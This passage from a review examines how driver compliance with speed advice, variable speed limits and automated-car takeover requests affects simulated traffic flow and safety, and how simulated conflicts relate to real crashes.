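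Some of these values are unrealistic. The best constant speed on the simulated road was 8.65 m/s (31 km/h), so a driver with the largest negative offset would drive at only 4 km/h. Simulated drivers are as likely to go too slowly as too fast, although *PeRP* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the model, cites a survey in which drivers tended to exceed speed limits. The delay doesn't distinguish between drivers who respond late on purpose and those who aren't paying attention. No simulated driver stops following the advice altogether.

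*A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes* (2020) varies aggressiveness and inattentiveness separately and counts simulated crashes, but it is not about drivers who receive advice.

Researchers can also estimate drivers' compliance from data. *Modeling Microscopic Driver Behavior under Variable Speed Limits* measured compliance in a driving simulator and used the results in a traffic model. *Modeling Driver Behavior in Speed Advisory Systems* (2025) describes a model that also updates during the drive. These updates improved its predictions most when drivers departed from the advised speed.

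Models of route advice use similar methods. *How Does Driver Non-compliance Destroy Traffic Routing Control?* (2023) lets the compliance rate change with the state of the traffic. Bang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance*, trained a program on past choices to predict whether a traveller would take the recommended route. Its predictions were right about 86% of the time, but the travellers appear to have been simulated, and real travellers could be harder to predict.

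### Why half the compliance need not give half the benefit

On a single-lane road, a driver who slows down also slows everyone behind. Suppose ten cars travel close together and each driver complies with probability *p*. A car can keep its usual speed only if neither its own driver nor anyone ahead complies, so the average share of cars that slow down is

1 − [(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + … + (1 − *p*)¹⁰] / 10

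On a wider road, drivers who ignore the advice can overtake, which leaves the traffic moving at two speeds. If those who comply drive at 80 km/h and the others at 100, the standard deviation of speed is

20 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)]

| Drivers who comply | Cars that slow down, single lane | Standard deviation of speed, wider road |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 km/h |
| 20% | 64% | 8 km/h |
| 50% | 90% | 10 km/h |
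| 80% | 98% | 8 km/h |
| 100% | 100% | 0 km/h |

On the single-lane road, 20% compliance gives almost two-thirds of the full effect. On the wider road, 20% compliance creates a mixture of speeds, which could cause more braking and lane changes even though the average speed falls. Real motorways are between the two, because drivers can't always overtake and their speeds vary even without advice.

Hasan and colleagues simulated 40 cars on a circular lane with no overtaking, where a single driver has a lot of influence. Only one car received advice. Its average speed was 6.5 m/s with constant advice and 7.9 m/s with the best-scoring version of their system, but the standard deviation of its speed rose from 1.6 to 3.3 m/s. The study measured congestion, and a system that reduces it could still make conflicts more likely if it makes cars speed up and slow down more.

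Cho, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Transfer Learning for Traffic Optimization with Coarse-Grained Advisory Autonomy*, cite work by Kim and colleagues in which small delays in responding and small speed errors sharply reduced the benefit of advice that didn't allow for them. This result also concerns traffic flow, not safety.

### Variable speed limits

Road operators can change variable speed limits to suit the traffic or the weather. Hellinga and Allaby estimated that these limits could reduce the potential for crashes by up to 40%, but they assumed high compliance, which they thought would probably require automated speed enforcement.

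In *Impact of Driver Compliance on the Safety and Operational Impacts*, Hellinga and Mandelzys (2011) simulated motorway traffic with variable speed limits at several levels of driver compliance. The effects of the limits were very sensitive to compliance. Higher compliance was correlated with greater safety and shorter travel times.

The size of the effect also depended strongly on the rules for raising and lowering the limit. Hellinga and Mandelzys conclude that operators can't choose those rules separately from how strictly they enforce the limit. One possible reason, based on the two-speed illustration, is that speeds vary twice as much when half of drivers ignore a 40 km/h reduction as when half ignore a 20 km/h reduction.

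A later simulation of speed advice in the rain gives contradictory results. Peng, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Lane level joint control of off-ramp and main line speed guidance*, modelled 2 km of a three-lane motorway in Xi'an, China, before an exit. As the rain grew heavier, the system advised drivers to slow down earlier and more gradually. Drivers' desired speed was the lowest of three values:

- the speed that the traffic density allowed
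- the speed that visibility allowed
- (1 + *γ*) × the advised speed.

Peng and colleagues call *γ* the rate of noncompliance, but in this formula it raises the cap on everyone's speed. When *γ* is 0.3, all drivers may go 30% faster than advised, so *γ* isn't the share of drivers who disobey. Once traffic or rain holds drivers below that cap, raising *γ* further has no effect.

The team varied *γ* from 0 to 1. At 0.7, total travel time was 7% lower than at 0. At 1, the standard deviation of speed, which they used to measure safety, was 18% to 37% lower, depending on the lane. By these figures, disregarding advice made traffic faster and more uniform, but the paper's abstract and conclusion state that results improve as more drivers comply.

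The team may have reversed the labels in the analysis, or the conclusion may be wrong. The shorter travel time fits the formula, since a higher cap lets cars go faster. More uniform speeds are also possible, because the formula has all drivers disobey to the same degree rather than mixing those who comply with those who don't. Until the contradiction is resolved, the study is not good evidence on whether compliance makes traffic safer.

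### Automated cars at roadworks

Xu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety*, simulated late takeovers instead of disregarded speed advice. They modelled roadworks on an eight-lane Shanghai expressway with two lanes closed and a normal limit of 80 km/h.

An automated car asks its driver to take over when its distance to the obstacle falls below

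threshold × speed + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

If the driver doesn't respond to a prompt within a set time, the car brakes to a stop. With a limit of ten seconds and braking at 3 m/s², a car travelling at 80 km/h prompts the driver about 300 m before the point where it would stop.

A driver who does respond may drive badly at first. The simulation gives each driver an ability between 0 and 1 at takeover, and this ability then recovers by about 0.2 per second. Drivers with the "aggressive" takeover style are the most attentive and start at 0.7 on average, so they recover fully in about 1.5 seconds. "Conservative" drivers start at 0.3 and need about 3.5 seconds.

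The team varied seven factors, including traffic volume, takeover style and the share of automated cars. They ran 18 combinations twice each and counted conflicts, which are situations that could lead to a crash.

A common measure of conflict is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car that is 30 m behind another and 5 m/s faster has a time to collision of six seconds. Because the measure requires two moving vehicles, it doesn't cover a car that runs off the road or hits a barrier. Xu and colleagues therefore also looked for evasive actions, such as braking or changing lanes to avoid a collision. Accounting for single-vehicle crashes matters at roadworks because operators often schedule the work for quiet hours, when there are few other vehicles to hit.

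As the share of automated cars rose, single-vehicle conflicts fell, but conflicts between vehicles and total conflicts increased. Xu and colleagues suggest that more automated cars led to more takeovers, which disrupted traffic. They contrast their result with an earlier simulation of fully automated cars, in which conflicts approached zero as their share neared 100%.

The results on takeovers are less reliable. Conflicts were fewest with aggressive takeovers, which the team attributes to drivers taking over earlier. They were also fewest with the ten-second threshold, which had 14,290, compared with 38,016 at five seconds and 31,564 at 15 seconds. But none of the combinations with aggressive takeovers or the ten-second threshold used the heaviest traffic, while half of those with each alternative did. Lighter traffic could therefore explain much of both differences. The comparison by share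 of automated cars doesn't have this problem, because each share appears once at each traffic volume.

The simulation also has only one type of automated car, so it can't distinguish Level 2 from Level 3. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work with the same takeover model in which 7.7% to 16.2% of takeovers led to an automatic stop. If real drivers respond more reliably, the simulation overestimates the disruption. It also doesn't vary the share of drivers who ignore requests, so it can't show how much would be gained if more drivers complied.

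### How people in a simulator treated speed advice

Hasan and colleagues also tested their advice on 16 people in a driving simulator, and *Lessons in Cooperation* reports the interviews with them. Participants deviated from the advised speed both on purpose and by accident, as the model assumes, but their deliberate deviations were not fixed offsets.

All 16 drivers were very uncomfortable with advised speeds that seemed too fast and chose to ignore them. One ignored any advised speed above 20 mph. Another would speed up only if the car ahead was far enough away and their own speed was no more than 30 mph, but would follow advice to slow down. One driver deliberately ignored an instruction because they expected the next one to reverse it. A realistic model would therefore need compliance to depend on the advice, the gap ahead and the driver's previous experience.

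Eight participants said they would ignore at least some advice after losing trust in the system. A fixed compliance rate can't represent this, because one bad instruction may affect how the driver responds to later ones. Other traffic matters too, because drivers who followed advice to drive slowly felt pressure from the line of cars behind them. That pressure would probably be stronger on a real road.

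The assumed delay of two to six seconds fits the interviews better. Some versions of the system changed the advice every five seconds, and participants complained that they had too little time to respond. At that rate, a simulated driver with a six-second delay would always be following an instruction that the system had already replaced.

Following advice can also distract drivers. Nine of the 16 drivers found the advice on the speedometer distracting at times. The equation used to train the system has no term for distraction, so a simulated driver can comply perfectly without paying any less attention to the road.

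There were 14 collisions during the experiment. The researchers repeated each trial that ended in one, so the congestion results exclude the drives most relevant to safety. It is unclear whether the advice caused the collisions, because the participants were also getting used to a simulator. Drivers on the road might comply less than the participants, who were mostly in their early twenties and had agreed to follow the advice unless it seemed unsafe.

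### From simulated conflicts to crashes

It is unclear how well simulated conflicts predict real crashes. Xu and colleagues cite research that found one crash for every 178 times the automation disengaged. But they also report that Californian test vehicles had more than 160,000 disengagements and just over 100 crash reports, or roughly one crash per 1,600 disengagements. Crash estimates from the same simulated count could therefore differ ninefold, depending on which ratio is used.

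A fall in conflicts may also overstate the fall in crashes. Suppose attentive drivers have 600,000 conflicts, of which one in 10,000 leads to a crash, and inattentive drivers have 400,000, of which one in 1,000 does. That makes 460 crashes from a million conflicts. If advice prevents 400,000 of the attentive drivers' conflicts and none of the others, conflicts fall by 40% but crashes fall by only about 9%, to 420.

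*From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) proposes simulating drivers' errors directly. For example, a distracted driver's car might continue in a straight line, and the simulation would calculate whether it hits anything. This could show which errors end in a crash, but researchers would still need to know how often drivers make them.

The game-theoretic simulation produces crash rates per million miles, which its researchers compared with data from an American naturalistic driving study, though they called this only a "semi-quantitative" check. A similar check for driving advice would need real crash rates at different levels of compliance, which existing crash records don't provide.
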